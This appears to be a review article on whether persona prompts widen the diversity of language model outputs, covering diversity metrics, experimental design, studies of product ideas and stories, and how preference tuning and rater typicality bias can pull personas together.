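| Nurse | Chess player | Total | Due to the persona | Left within each persona |
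|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a river | Always a thief | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| River or thief, by a fair coin | River or thief, by a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| River 90% of the time | Thief 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

In every row, half of the pooled answers are rivers and half are thieves, so the total is always 1 bit. But in the second row, none of this variety comes from the personas, because the experimenter could have drawn the same pool from either one alone.

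Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, extended this split to data without clear categories. They write the Vendi score as a product of two factors, one for variety that comes from differences between prompts and one for variety that remains when prompts are similar. In one example, an image generator drew many breeds of dog and bird from similar prompts, then drew the same dog and bird in many scenes from varied prompts. The ordinary Vendi score was higher for the second set, but the score that discounts variety due to the prompts was higher for the first. Jalali and colleagues wanted to isolate the model's own variety, whereas a persona experiment is mainly about the variety that comes from differences between prompts.

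Moon and colleagues used a simpler version based on embedding distance, defined as 1 minus cosine similarity. They subtracted the average distance between answers under the same persona from the average distance between answers under different personas. For randomly chosen personas on Infinity-Chat, the difference was 0.068. Together with their overall similarity scores, this implies average distances of about 0.15 between personas and 0.08 within them, compared with 0.05 without a persona. Part of the gain in variety therefore came from more varied answers within each persona.

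For numerical answers, such as survey ratings, variety can be measured with variance instead of entropy. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey and asked GPT-5-mini 15 questions that the same people had answered. The model's answers had only 62% of the variance of people's answers. On a scale where the variance of people's answers is 1, the traits in the personas explained 0.19 for people and 0.47 for the model, leaving 0.81 and 0.15 unexplained. Compared with people's answers, the model's differed too much between different personas and too little between similar ones.

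Murthy and colleagues make a related comparison between variation within each simulated individual and variation across the whole population. Other measures, including coverage, uniformity and complexity, describe how a simulated population fills the range of possible answers.

### What a sound test needs

Separating the variety between personas from the variety within each one requires several answers per persona. With only one answer each, every persona appears to have a fixed opinion, and all the variety seems to come from differences between personas. The personas in the table that answer at random would then look the same as those with firm preferences. Setting the temperature to 0 causes the same problem because it removes most of the within-persona variety.

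Even repeated samples can give a wrong estimate if there are few of them. If the two coin-tossing personas give ten answers each, one might produce seven rivers and the other four. The personas' contribution would then come out at about 0.07 bits, although the true amount is 0. Shuffling the persona labels many times and recalculating each time shows how large a value chance alone can produce.

An experiment also needs a baseline with the same number of answers generated without a persona. Suppose a model without a persona picks a river 80% of the time, a thief 15% and a weaver 5%. One answer contains one idea, but ten contain an average of 2.2 different ideas and fifty contain 2.9. Comparing fifty personas with a single plain answer would therefore attribute to the personas variety that resampling could have produced. Moon and colleagues avoided this problem on Infinity-Chat by comparing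 ten answers from each of five personas with fifty answers from the plain prompt.

Any extra text in the prompt may change the answers, whether or not it describes a person. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) sent models 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", running each one 100 times. Gemma 3 4B named a median of 18 different items per request across the 100 runs. Putting a new random word before the request in each run raised the median to 35, and a random sentence raised it to 31. Strings of random letters also increased the variety. The effect was much smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 16 items to 18 with a random word and 17 with a random sentence.

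Mutual information would count this effect as due to the persona, because different texts lead to different answers. To test whether the description of a person matters, an experimenter needs a control in which unrelated passages of similar length replace the personas. Each passage should be used for as many answers as each persona. Agrawal and Goyal drew a new word for every run, which would give the control an advantage over a persona reused ten times.

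The last requirement is a check on quality, since nonsense can score well on variety. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise pairing the Vendi score with a separate measure of quality. Personas can also make a model worse at following the request. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), adding a persona cut the odds that an answer met a given constraint by a factor of about eight. Answers with personas were longer, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result.

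Automatic judges are only a partial solution. Moon and colleagues used one model to screen out invalid answers and to rate quality on Infinity-Chat. The screen rejected only 0.25% of the answers that people had rated as good. The quality ratings were much less reliable. Their rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.16, while the correlation between two halves of the human raters was 0.62. A test that relies on such ratings could easily miss a moderate loss of quality, so people should rate at least a sample of the answers.

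### Persona differences that are noise

A difference between personas can appear consistently across repeated samples but disappear when the experimenter rewords the prompt. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested this with about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as maths, history, medicine and social norms. It used 41 personas, including a biologist, a Republican and an old person, and five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered as each persona under 48 settings, which were every combination of four ways of introducing the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures.

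For a given persona, the average difference in accuracy between two settings ranged from 1.0 percentage point for Qwen2.5 7B to 6.6 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. How the question was asked mattered more than the temperature. For every model, the best and worst personas changed between a setting the researchers had identified as stable and one they had identified as unstable. Anyone who tested only one of these settings could have reported a persona effect that would not appear in the other.

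Guerra-Solano and Li also checked whether a persona answered the same questions correctly in every setting. Of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, Qwen2.5 14B got 53% wrong in at least one other. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figure was 99.96%. The measure is strict, because a single mistake in 48 attempts makes a question count as inconsistent. With only 12 of the settings, Qwen2.5 14B's figure fell to 32%. Llama 3.2 1B was right only 35% of the time overall, so much of its inconsistency may have come from guessing.

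The experiment measured accuracy on questions with correct answers, not variety on open-ended ones. Results were about equally unstable for every group of personas, including a baseline group with a generic human and no persona, so the experiment doesn't show that personas cause the instability. But it is good evidence that researchers shouldn't trust a ranking of personas from a single prompt, at least with small models.

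Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, found a similar problem with personality questionnaires, which have no correct answers. They gave 13 open models five personas from the Nemotron data and varied four things that should have made no difference: the wording of the persona, the instruction, the wording of the question and the symbols for the options, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. For many questions, these changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did. This compares the combined effect of four sources of noise with that of one signal, and the five personas may not have differed much in personality. But the instruction and the option symbols usually had more effect than rewording the persona, so an experimenter who varies only the persona text will underestimate the noise.

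*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates two sources of noise. It measures random variation by repeating one prompt with ten random seeds, and the effect of wording by running 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. Researchers should treat a persona difference as real only if it is larger than both.

Some persona differences pass this test easily. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models took on personas of different intensities and then filled in a questionnaire. The choice of persona accounted for 92% of the variance in their scores, the wording of the prompt for less than 1%, and differences between repeated conversations for about 7%. These personas were designed to differ in intensity, so a large effect is less surprising than it would be for five ordinary personas from a library.

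## Do persona prompts widen what a model writes?

Changing the persona nearly always changes a model's wording, and in some tasks it changes the ideas too. The Persona Hub paper makes the boldest claim. It compared a few hundred pairs of maths problems and concluded that its persona library could keep a billion pieces of synthetic data varied.

### From pairs of problems to a billion

Ge and colleagues took 100 pairs of personas at each of three levels of similarity, where the embeddings of the two descriptions had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A model wrote one maths problem for each persona at temperature 0, and the team measured how similar the two problems in each pair were. More similar personas tended to lead to more similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the persona descriptions.

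The team also tried pairs of personas with a similarity of 0.9, the level above which Persona Hub's filter removes a description as a duplicate. Most of the resulting problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75, with little difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Problems became more alike when the prompt also required them to involve finance and probability, because a more specific request leaves less for the persona to change.

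Ge and colleagues inferred from these results that Persona Hub can ensure varied data "even at a billion scale". The test shows that editing the persona changes the problem, since a model at temperature 0 gives almost the same answer to the same prompt. But it includes no baseline for how similar two unrelated maths problems are, so a score of 0.6 is hard to interpret. It would show a strong resemblance if unrelated problems typically scored 0.2, but only a slight one if they scored 0.5.

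Even with a baseline, the average distance between pairs would be a very poor measure of duplication in a huge collection. Suppose the model wrote a billion problems using only a million different exercises, all equally often. Each exercise would appear about a thousand times, but two problems picked at random would share an exercise only once in a million times. A sample of 100 pairs would almost certainly contain no match.

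Ge and colleagues compared problems from pairs of similar personas, which makes a match more likely than random pairing would but misses duplicates from very different personas. A linguist and a baker could get the same exercise about overlapping sets, one about phrases and the other about pastries, and the different stories might keep the embedding similarity low. A better test would find the closest match to each problem in the whole collection and record how often that match is a near-copy as the collection grows from a thousand problems to a million. The team had generated 1.09 million problems, enough to run this test.

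### More varied wording, but perhaps the same ideas

Kambhatla and colleagues tested the claim about variety more directly, mostly with measures of wording. They first compared two sets of instructions that models had written from personas, one from Persona Hub and one from Tulu 3, with two sets written by people. The persona-based instructions were less varied on all five measures. Their compression ratios were higher (2.84 and 3.20, against 2.47 and 2.58 for the human sets), and their n-gram diversity was lower (2.00 and 1.51, against 2.44 and 2.33).

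This means a large persona library doesn't make synthetic instructions as varied as human ones. The comparison includes no synthetic instructions written without personas, so it doesn't show that personas reduce variety. Tulu 3's instructions also had to include constraints from a short list of types, which probably makes their wording repetitive whichever persona is used.

The main experiment used 100 creative-writing requests and 100 personas from Persona Hub. The researchers randomly paired each request with a different persona, scored the 100 answers together, and averaged the scores over many pairings. In some conditions, they asked the model to keep each answer to about the length of a human-written one. Besides the measures of wording, they used a homogenization score based on BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings in context and so can treat synonyms as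 similar. In the table, higher n-gram diversity means more variety, as do lower scores on the other three measures.

| Answers | Compression ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | BERTScore homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no persona | 2.36 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, persona | 2.27 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, length limit | 2.29 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
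| DeepSeek-V3, persona and length limit | 2.20 | 3.38 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no persona | 2.77 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, persona | 2.71 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, length limit | 2.57 | 3.08 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, persona and length limit | 2.51 | 3.08 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Personas made DeepSeek-V3's answers more varied on all three wording measures shown here, but its BERTScore homogenization stayed at 0.58. The length limit alone improved the compression ratio about as much as personas did, and improved the other measures more. Even without a persona, DeepSeek-V3's answers were more varied than the human answers on compression ratio and n-gram diversity, so personas don't explain that difference.

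Personas slightly improved Llama 3.3 70B's compression ratio but raised its self-repetition from 1.89 to 2.50. The length limit reduced self-repetition sharply, to 0.68 with personas and 0.52 without, and narrowed the gap to less than two standard deviations of the scores across pairings. The extra repetition may come partly from stock openings. In published samples, Llama began one answer "As a PR manager for influencers" and another "As a PR manager". Personas also made the lengths of DeepSeek-V3's answers more uniform.

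None of these scores measures whether personas lead to more ideas for a single request, because each batch contains 100 answers to 100 different requests. If one request asked for a metaphor about time, every persona could write that time is a river and the scores would hardly change, because each batch would contain only one such metaphor.

The published samples suggest that a persona can change how an answer is presented without changing what it recommends. Asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, Llama recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away, whether it was given no persona, the persona of a PR manager, or that of a PR manager who works with influencers. Only the presentation changed. With the last persona, Llama added that influencers love to take photos there. DeepSeek-V3 gave more sensible lists, but all three began with Napa Valley.

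### Ideas for new products

Testing whether personas change a model's ideas requires many answers to the same request. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) collected ideas for fitness products from 99 people and, in each condition, 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o. Each person or session gave ten ideas, one at a time, with the earlier ones still visible.

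In one condition, each session had its own persona drawn at random from Persona Hub, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding or an award-winning ink chemist. In a second condition, the personas were well-known figures from the fitness industry, such as Chip Wilson of the clothing brand Lululemon. The researchers call the first set "ordinary" personas and the second "creative" ones.

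They used a model to sort each idea into one of nine areas of fitness, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms. A set of dumbbells for travellers, for example, combines strength, convenience and traditional equipment. There are 810 possible combinations, and a set of ideas counts as more varied if it contains more of them. They chose not to rely on embeddings because wording affects the similarity scores too much. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, both from a model, scored 0.71.

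The researchers also tested asking the model for variety directly. In this procedure, the model writes ten short titles, revises them to be bolder and more different from one another, and expands them into full ideas. The table shows how many combinations each condition produced from up to 990 ideas. The 99 people produced 208 combinations.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
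| No persona | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Revise to be distinct | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas, revise to be distinct | 264 | 263 | 274 |

This is strong evidence that personas can widen the range of ideas, not only the wording. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 did far less, taking GPT-4o from 89 combinations to 97, and at 2.0 its output was often incoherent. With all three models, the ordinary personas also increased variety more than the instruction to revise did.

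Sessions without a persona tend to begin with much the same ideas, and personas can reduce this overlap. When Deng and colleagues took only the first idea from each of ten sessions, GPT-4o produced an average of 6.0 different combinations without a persona and 9.5 with ordinary personas, while groups of ten people produced 9.0. Revision or an instruction to make ideas distinct can't do much about this overlap, because a session has no access to what the other sessions have written.

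Within a session, ordinary personas had the opposite effect. Each idea belongs to three categories, so it can add up to three new ones to the session. Sessions without a persona gained about 1.02 new categories per idea, almost exactly the same as people, while sessions with ordinary personas gained only 0.88. The persona description stays in the prompt, so a model given a persona who cares about libraries may keep returning to books and reading. The revision procedure raised the rate to 1.35 without personas and 1.07 with them, which explains why the combination gave the best results overall.

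Deng and colleagues changed several things at once in that procedure, since the model also wrote all ten ideas together instead of one at a time. When they repeated the test with ideas written one at a time, personas with revision still did best, but by a smaller margin. The same instructions didn't help people. The 83 who revised their ideas produced 184 combinations, compared with 196 for the 83 who didn't.

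GPT-4o and people both found 208 combinations, but these may not be the same combinations, so the result concerns the range of outputs, not coverage of human ideas. In repeated samples of ten participants, people found slightly more combinations than GPT-4o, 59.2 against 57.4. Deng and colleagues leave the link between variety and usefulness to later work, so some of the extra combinations could be poor products.

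It is also doubtful that ordinary people make better personas than creative people. The creative personas all came from the fitness industry, while the ordinary ones could come from any walk of life, so the ordinary set may have done better because it covered more subjects. A fairer test would include famous chefs, architects and composers among the creative personas.

The need for a way to vary outputs seems to be growing. Without personas, the first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Ten identical ideas would cover three. With personas, the two models covered similar numbers of categories.

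Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, reached similar conclusions with a different brief, which asked for a product that college students could buy for under $50. Randomly assigned personas brought the variety of a model's ideas almost up to the human level, but so did other methods, including randomly assigned design constraints, step-by-step prompting and pooling ideas from different companies' models. Design constraints vary the prompt without describing a person, so much of a persona's effect on product ideas may come from giving each session a different starting point.

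Asking for more ideas also helps. Terwiesch and colleagues found that a model's coverage of the idea space kept improving between 100 and 1,000 ideas, although it had trouble reaching some regions that people had explored. Deng and colleagues kept the number of ideas equal across conditions, but they had no condition with unrelated text in place of the persona, so some of the gain might come from adding text to the prompt rather than from the persona itself.

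### Stories

Personas may also help when people write with a model's assistance. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, every participant who got help received plot ideas that a model had generated from the same prompt, and their stories were more alike than those of people who wrote alone. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended this experiment by generating the plot ideas under different personas. Plots from the same persona resembled one another, but plots from different personas differed enough to give participants a varied pool.

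This matches Deng and colleagues' finding for products, where each persona narrowed its own session but the sessions differed more from one another. Personas don't always narrow a session, though. With GPT-4o, product sessions with creative personas gained about 0.99 categories per idea, not reliably lower than the 1.02 without a persona. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, creative personas narrowed a session as much as ordinary ones did.

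A writer who wants twenty plots should probably ask twenty personas for one each. Asking one persona for all twenty would lose most of the variety that comes from using different personas, and the plots might also stay close to that persona's interests.

Other common ways to increase variety work poorly for stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that stories remained homogeneous even when the model was told to avoid the ones it had already written. Changing top-p had no consistent effect. In a comparison of OLMo models, changing the temperature appreciably affected only the one that had just been through instruction tuning. Its self-similarity fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, but its stories were still rarely more similar to a human story than to one another. The experiment didn't include personas, so it doesn't show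 whether they would do better.

The most elaborate use of personas for stories gives less evidence on this question than it might appear to. *A Persona-Augmented Multi-Agent System for Varied Narrative Generation* (Sillano, Arbore and De Russis, 2026) describes a system that splits a writing prompt into several tasks and invents a persona for each. In one mode, the personas take turns, each building on the previous one's text. In the other, they write separate parts of the story at the same time, and another model merges them.

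On 500 prompts, the researchers measured how far each finished story was from one that GPT-5.2 wrote in a single step. The average embedding distance in meaning was 0.276 when the personas took turns and 0.190 when they worked in parallel. The average distance in style was 0.198 when they took turns but only 0.040 when they worked in parallel, perhaps because the merging step smoothed out the separate voices.

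Sillano and colleagues compared the single-step story with itself, so its distance was zero. A second single-step story would also have differed from the first, and without that distance we can't tell how much of the 0.276 exceeds the ordinary variation between single-step stories. The measure also doesn't compare the system's own stories with one another, so a system that wrote the same unusual story every time could still score well.

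The experiment also can't isolate the effect of personas, because the system used several models, planned the story in stages and, when the personas took turns, used about 16 times as many tokens. A version with the same stages and models but no personas would be a much better comparison. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the stories, so some of the distance could come from plots that no longer made sense.

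### Does a more detailed persona help?

Most of the gains so far came from short persona descriptions, often no more than a sentence. Several persona libraries contain far more detail, on the assumption that it makes each persona more distinctive. The evidence on this looks contradictory, mostly because researchers have added different kinds of detail and measured different outcomes.

Kambhatla and colleagues shortened each of their Persona Hub descriptions to its first clause, so that a PR manager who knows about strategy and press releases for influencers became just "a PR manager". The short descriptions worked about as well as the full ones. DeepSeek-V3's compression ratio was 2.30 with short descriptions and 2.27 with full ones, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 2.71 with either. Under the length limit, DeepSeek-V3's answers for the short and full versions of a persona averaged 0.79 in embedding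 similarity. Similarity tended to be higher for longer requests, which fits the finding from Persona Hub's finance problems that specific requests leave less for the persona to change.

Detail in a persona can still matter for particular requests. One prompt told the model that aliens had given it the power to solve any problem on Earth. Without a persona, DeepSeek-V3 wrote about disease, hunger and the climate. As "an academic", it wrote about submitting its alien knowledge to peer review, then tackling climate change, poverty and disease. As an academic who specialises in historical clothing, it proposed replacing fast fashion with natural dyes and other old techniques. The speciality produced a new idea here, while the job title mostly added an academic's attitude to similar ideas. Measures of repeated words and phrases can easily miss this difference.

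Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that adding attributes to personas brought them closer together. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a personal background, one at a time. Each persona answered a fixed set of questions about tastes and attitudes. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, over all the answers to get one vector per persona.

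For Qwen-72B-Vision-Instruct, the average distance between these vectors fell from 14.38 with age and gender to 7.55 with education added, then to 6.33 and 5.90. Longer text did not cause the drop, since the distance rose from 14.57 to 15.39 when the team kept the attributes the same and expanded the description from 15 tokens to about 2,050. Personas from Persona Hub averaged 6.84 and those from Nemotron 5.25, both far below the age-and-gender personas.

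Part of the fall may be due to dilution. Suppose each attribute pushes the hidden state equally strongly in its own direction, and the final state is the average of these pushes. The typical distance between two personas with k attributes would then be proportional to 1/√k, since each attribute counts for less as others are added. Starting from 7.55 with three attributes, this would give 6.54 with four and 5.85 with five, close to the measured values. Dilution would not explain why adding education as the third attribute nearly halved the distance, because it should only have reduced it to about 11.7.

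A smaller average distance also doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of outputs. Each new attribute multiplies the number of possible personas, and many of the new ones fall between existing ones, which lowers the average distance without removing the extremes. Averaging over all the questions also hides some differences, since two personas can differ in one direction on advertising and in the opposite direction on lifestyle, and these differences cancel out. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, personas from Persona Hub produced as many combinations of product ideas as people did, even though Bhattacharyya and colleagues found such personas fairly close together inside the model.

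Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that simple personas gave more accurate predictions than detailed ones. Simulated readers with only an age and a gender correctly predicted whether a marketing email would get a high or low click rate 70% of the time, compared with about 59% for detailed profiles of the brand's ideal customers. For engagement with companies' tweets, average accuracy was about 62% with simple personas and 53% with detailed ones. The simple personas could represent a wider public than the target-customer profiles, so the difference may depend on who was in the simulated audience as well as on how detailed each persona was. These figures also measure the accuracy of a group's average judgement, which can improve without any increase in variety.

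In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that a good simulation needs only more detailed and realistic profiles. They gave one DeepSeek model a 120-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. For each of five personas, the model took the test about 300 times with a full profile and about 300 times with a reduced one that kept little more than age, gender and occupation.

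With the full profiles, repeated results from one persona varied less and the personas became easier to tell apart. The researchers used a clustering program to group the results without persona labels, then scored how well the groups matched the personas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. The score rose from 0.73 to 0.98 for all five personas, and from 0.08 to 0.92 for the pair that was hardest to separate. The distance between that pair's average results grew only a little, from 2.00 to 2.57, and most of the improvement came from less scatter around each average.

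Bai and colleagues then compared simulated populations of 600 with human data on how personality changes with age. The distance from the human curves was 70.25 for ordinary model-written profiles, 63.45 when the prompt told the model to answer honestly and not to idealise itself, 51.21 for novel-style profiles of at least 2,000 words, and 23.75 for fictional characters taken from Wikidata, an open database.

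These steps change more than the amount of detail. The second uses the same profiles with a different instruction, and the last replaces characters invented by a model with characters created by people. The model may also know many of those characters from its training data. The falling distances are therefore good evidence that the source and style of a profile matter, but they don't establish a general rule about its length. A cleaner test of length would shorten the same novel-like profiles in stages and repeat the questionnaire each time.

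The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kambhatla and colleagues measured the wording of answers to different requests, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured average distances inside the model, and Bai and colleagues measured how consistent and humanlike personality test results were. A detailed persona could make those test results more consistent and humanlike without making a set of short stories more varied.

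A more detailed persona description tends to reduce the variety of answers within each persona, because it rules out more answers, but it increases the variety between personas if it makes them easier to tell apart. These effects can cancel out, and total variety falls if the detailed personas all produce the same answer.

For someone who only wants more ideas, many short, dissimilar personas are therefore a sensible starting point, and a life story for each is probably not worth the extra tokens. Detail is easier to justify when a persona has to stay in character over many answers, or when its speciality bears directly on the request, as the clothing historian's did.

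## Why might alignment tuning pull personas together?

Personas add variety only if the model still writes differently for different personas, and alignment tuning may weaken that. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF reduces variety among answers to one request and also makes answers to different requests more alike, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The second effect matters more here because a persona prompt works by changing the request, so a model that responds less to changes in the request may also respond less to a change of persona.

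### A reward that ignores the persona

Preference tuning pushes a model toward answers with a high reward while keeping it close to where it started. In RLHF, the tuned distribution π should make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As before, x is the request and y is an answer. The reward r(x, y) is a score for the answer, and E is the average over answers drawn from π. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before this stage of tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y | x) · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is 0 if π and π_ref are identical and grows as they become more different. The positive number β sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference.

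The best solution has a simple form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the distribution on the right π*, the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds its method on the same relationship, so the formula describes the target of both RLHF and DPO.

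Tuning multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales. Small differences in reward can have very large effects. At β = 0.1, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, even perfect training would therefore produce a distribution with a single peak.

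The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse does not contradict this, because it shows only that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. An answer with a probability of one in a million is still very unlikely to appear among fifty samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as merely opposing the pressure from the reward, which is why its strength matters so much.

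With a persona P in the prompt, the formula becomes

π(y | x, P) ∝ π_ref(y | x, P) · exp(r(x, y, P) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the reward for an answer is the same whatever the persona, P drops out of the last factor, and tuning tilts every persona toward the same answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nurse and a chess player each choose among three metaphors for time: a drip, a river and an opponent. Before tuning, the nurse's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chess player's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The total variation distance between them, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose tuning then multiplies the river's weight by 8, which requires a reward advantage of only about 0.21 at β = 0.1. The nurse's weights become 0.6, 2.4 and 0.1. Dividing them by their sum, 3.1, gives the second row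 of the table. The other rows show the effect of different rewards.

| Effect of the reward | Nurse (drip, river, opponent) | Chess player | Total variation distance | Between-persona variety | Within-persona variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.29 bits | 1.30 bits |
| River × 8 | 0.19, 0.77, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.77, 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 bits | 0.90 bits |
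| River ÷ 8 | 0.81, 0.05, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.05, 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.39 bits | 0.85 bits |
| River × 8, own image × 8 | 0.66, 0.33, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.33, 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.57 bits | 1.01 bits |

Favouring the river cuts between-persona variety by about two thirds and within-persona variety by less than a third. The shared reward pulls the personas together here because both already give the river as an answer. A shared reward can also push personas apart, which would happen to the nurse and the chess player if raters disliked rivers.

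The tilt also doesn't erase the persona. The nurse is six times as likely to choose a drip as to choose an opponent, both before and after tuning, because those two answers have the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues make the general point that tuning doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. If the formula describes real models well, a request that ruled out rivers would restore the original difference between the personas.

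### A reward for staying in character

In the last row of the table, the reward favours the river as before but also multiplies the weight of each persona's own image by 8. The distance between the personas rises to 0.64, higher than before tuning. A multiplier of 4.5 would have kept it at 0.5. Variety within each persona still falls. The nurse, for example, now hardly ever mentions an opponent. A strong reward for staying in character could produce personas that are easy to tell apart but behave like caricatures.

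Some developers reward models for keeping to a persona, although *CustomerSim* (2026) notes that most of this work concerns fictional characters, such as those in games. Ordinary preference data may also reward this somewhat, since a rater who can see the persona in the prompt may mark down an answer that ignores it.

Training on tasks with checkable answers gives a partial test, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a reward favors styles of reasoning that more often reach the right answer. If a correct answer counts for a factor of 8 and a wrong one for a factor of 1, a style that is right 90% of the time has its weight multiplied by 7.3, while one that is right 10% of the time has its weight multiplied by only 1.7. A model playing a small child may therefore lose the childish reasoning along with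 the wrong answers.

To test this, the team trained copies of one model on maths problems in different ways, then scored how consistently each copy played a role. The score fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after training with the answer-only reward. It rose to 3.41 when each training problem came with a randomly chosen persona, although the reward still didn't depend on the persona. This fits the formula, since a reward that ignores style doesn't push the model away from a persona's way of speaking, provided it leads to the right answer. However, the drop to 3.06 is small, and supervised training on the reference solutions lowered the score much further, to 2.53. The scores also measure fidelity to a role, so they don't show how varied a set of personas would be.

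The result also shows a gap in the derivation, because the formula gives the best solution only for requests that the training covers. If few of those requests contain a persona, how the model responds when asked to play a nurse or a chess player depends on how it generalises from requests without one, which the formula can't predict.

### Raters who prefer typical text

If preference tuning favours the river, something must give the river a higher reward. One candidate is human taste. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this "typicality bias" causes mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect training. They write the reward as

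r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer, α is the strength of the bias and ε(x) is noise. A pretrained base model's log-probability for the answer serves as a measure of how typical it is. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already likely under the reference model. Among equally good answers, γ = 2 has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5 when sampling whole answers.

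To check whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

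This is good evidence that raters reward typical text, but it is less clear that they do so out of bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may be easier for a base model to predict, so some of α could reflect real quality.

The effect on personas depends on what raters count as typical. They may prefer what most people would write. If the model without a persona gives the three metaphors probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and α = β, this bias multiplies the river's weight by 8 relative to the other two, as in the example. Raters may instead prefer what is typical of the persona, such as a nurse who sounds like the usual idea of a nurse. With γ = 2, the nurse's probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the distance from the chess player rises from 0.5 to 0.76. This second bias would produce stereotypes, with too much difference between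 personas and too little within each one. Suchecki and Florès found that pattern in simulated survey answers, although they didn't test what caused it. The HelpSteer analysis doesn't separate the two kinds of bias.

Zhang and colleagues derived a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, from their explanation. If a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, a model asked for a range of jokes should give the most typical range, which may be close to the variety it learned in pretraining. In their demonstration, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told the same joke when asked for one about coffee. Verbalized Sampling instead asks for several answers, such as five coffee jokes, along with the probability of each. The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below 0.10, which increases variety further.

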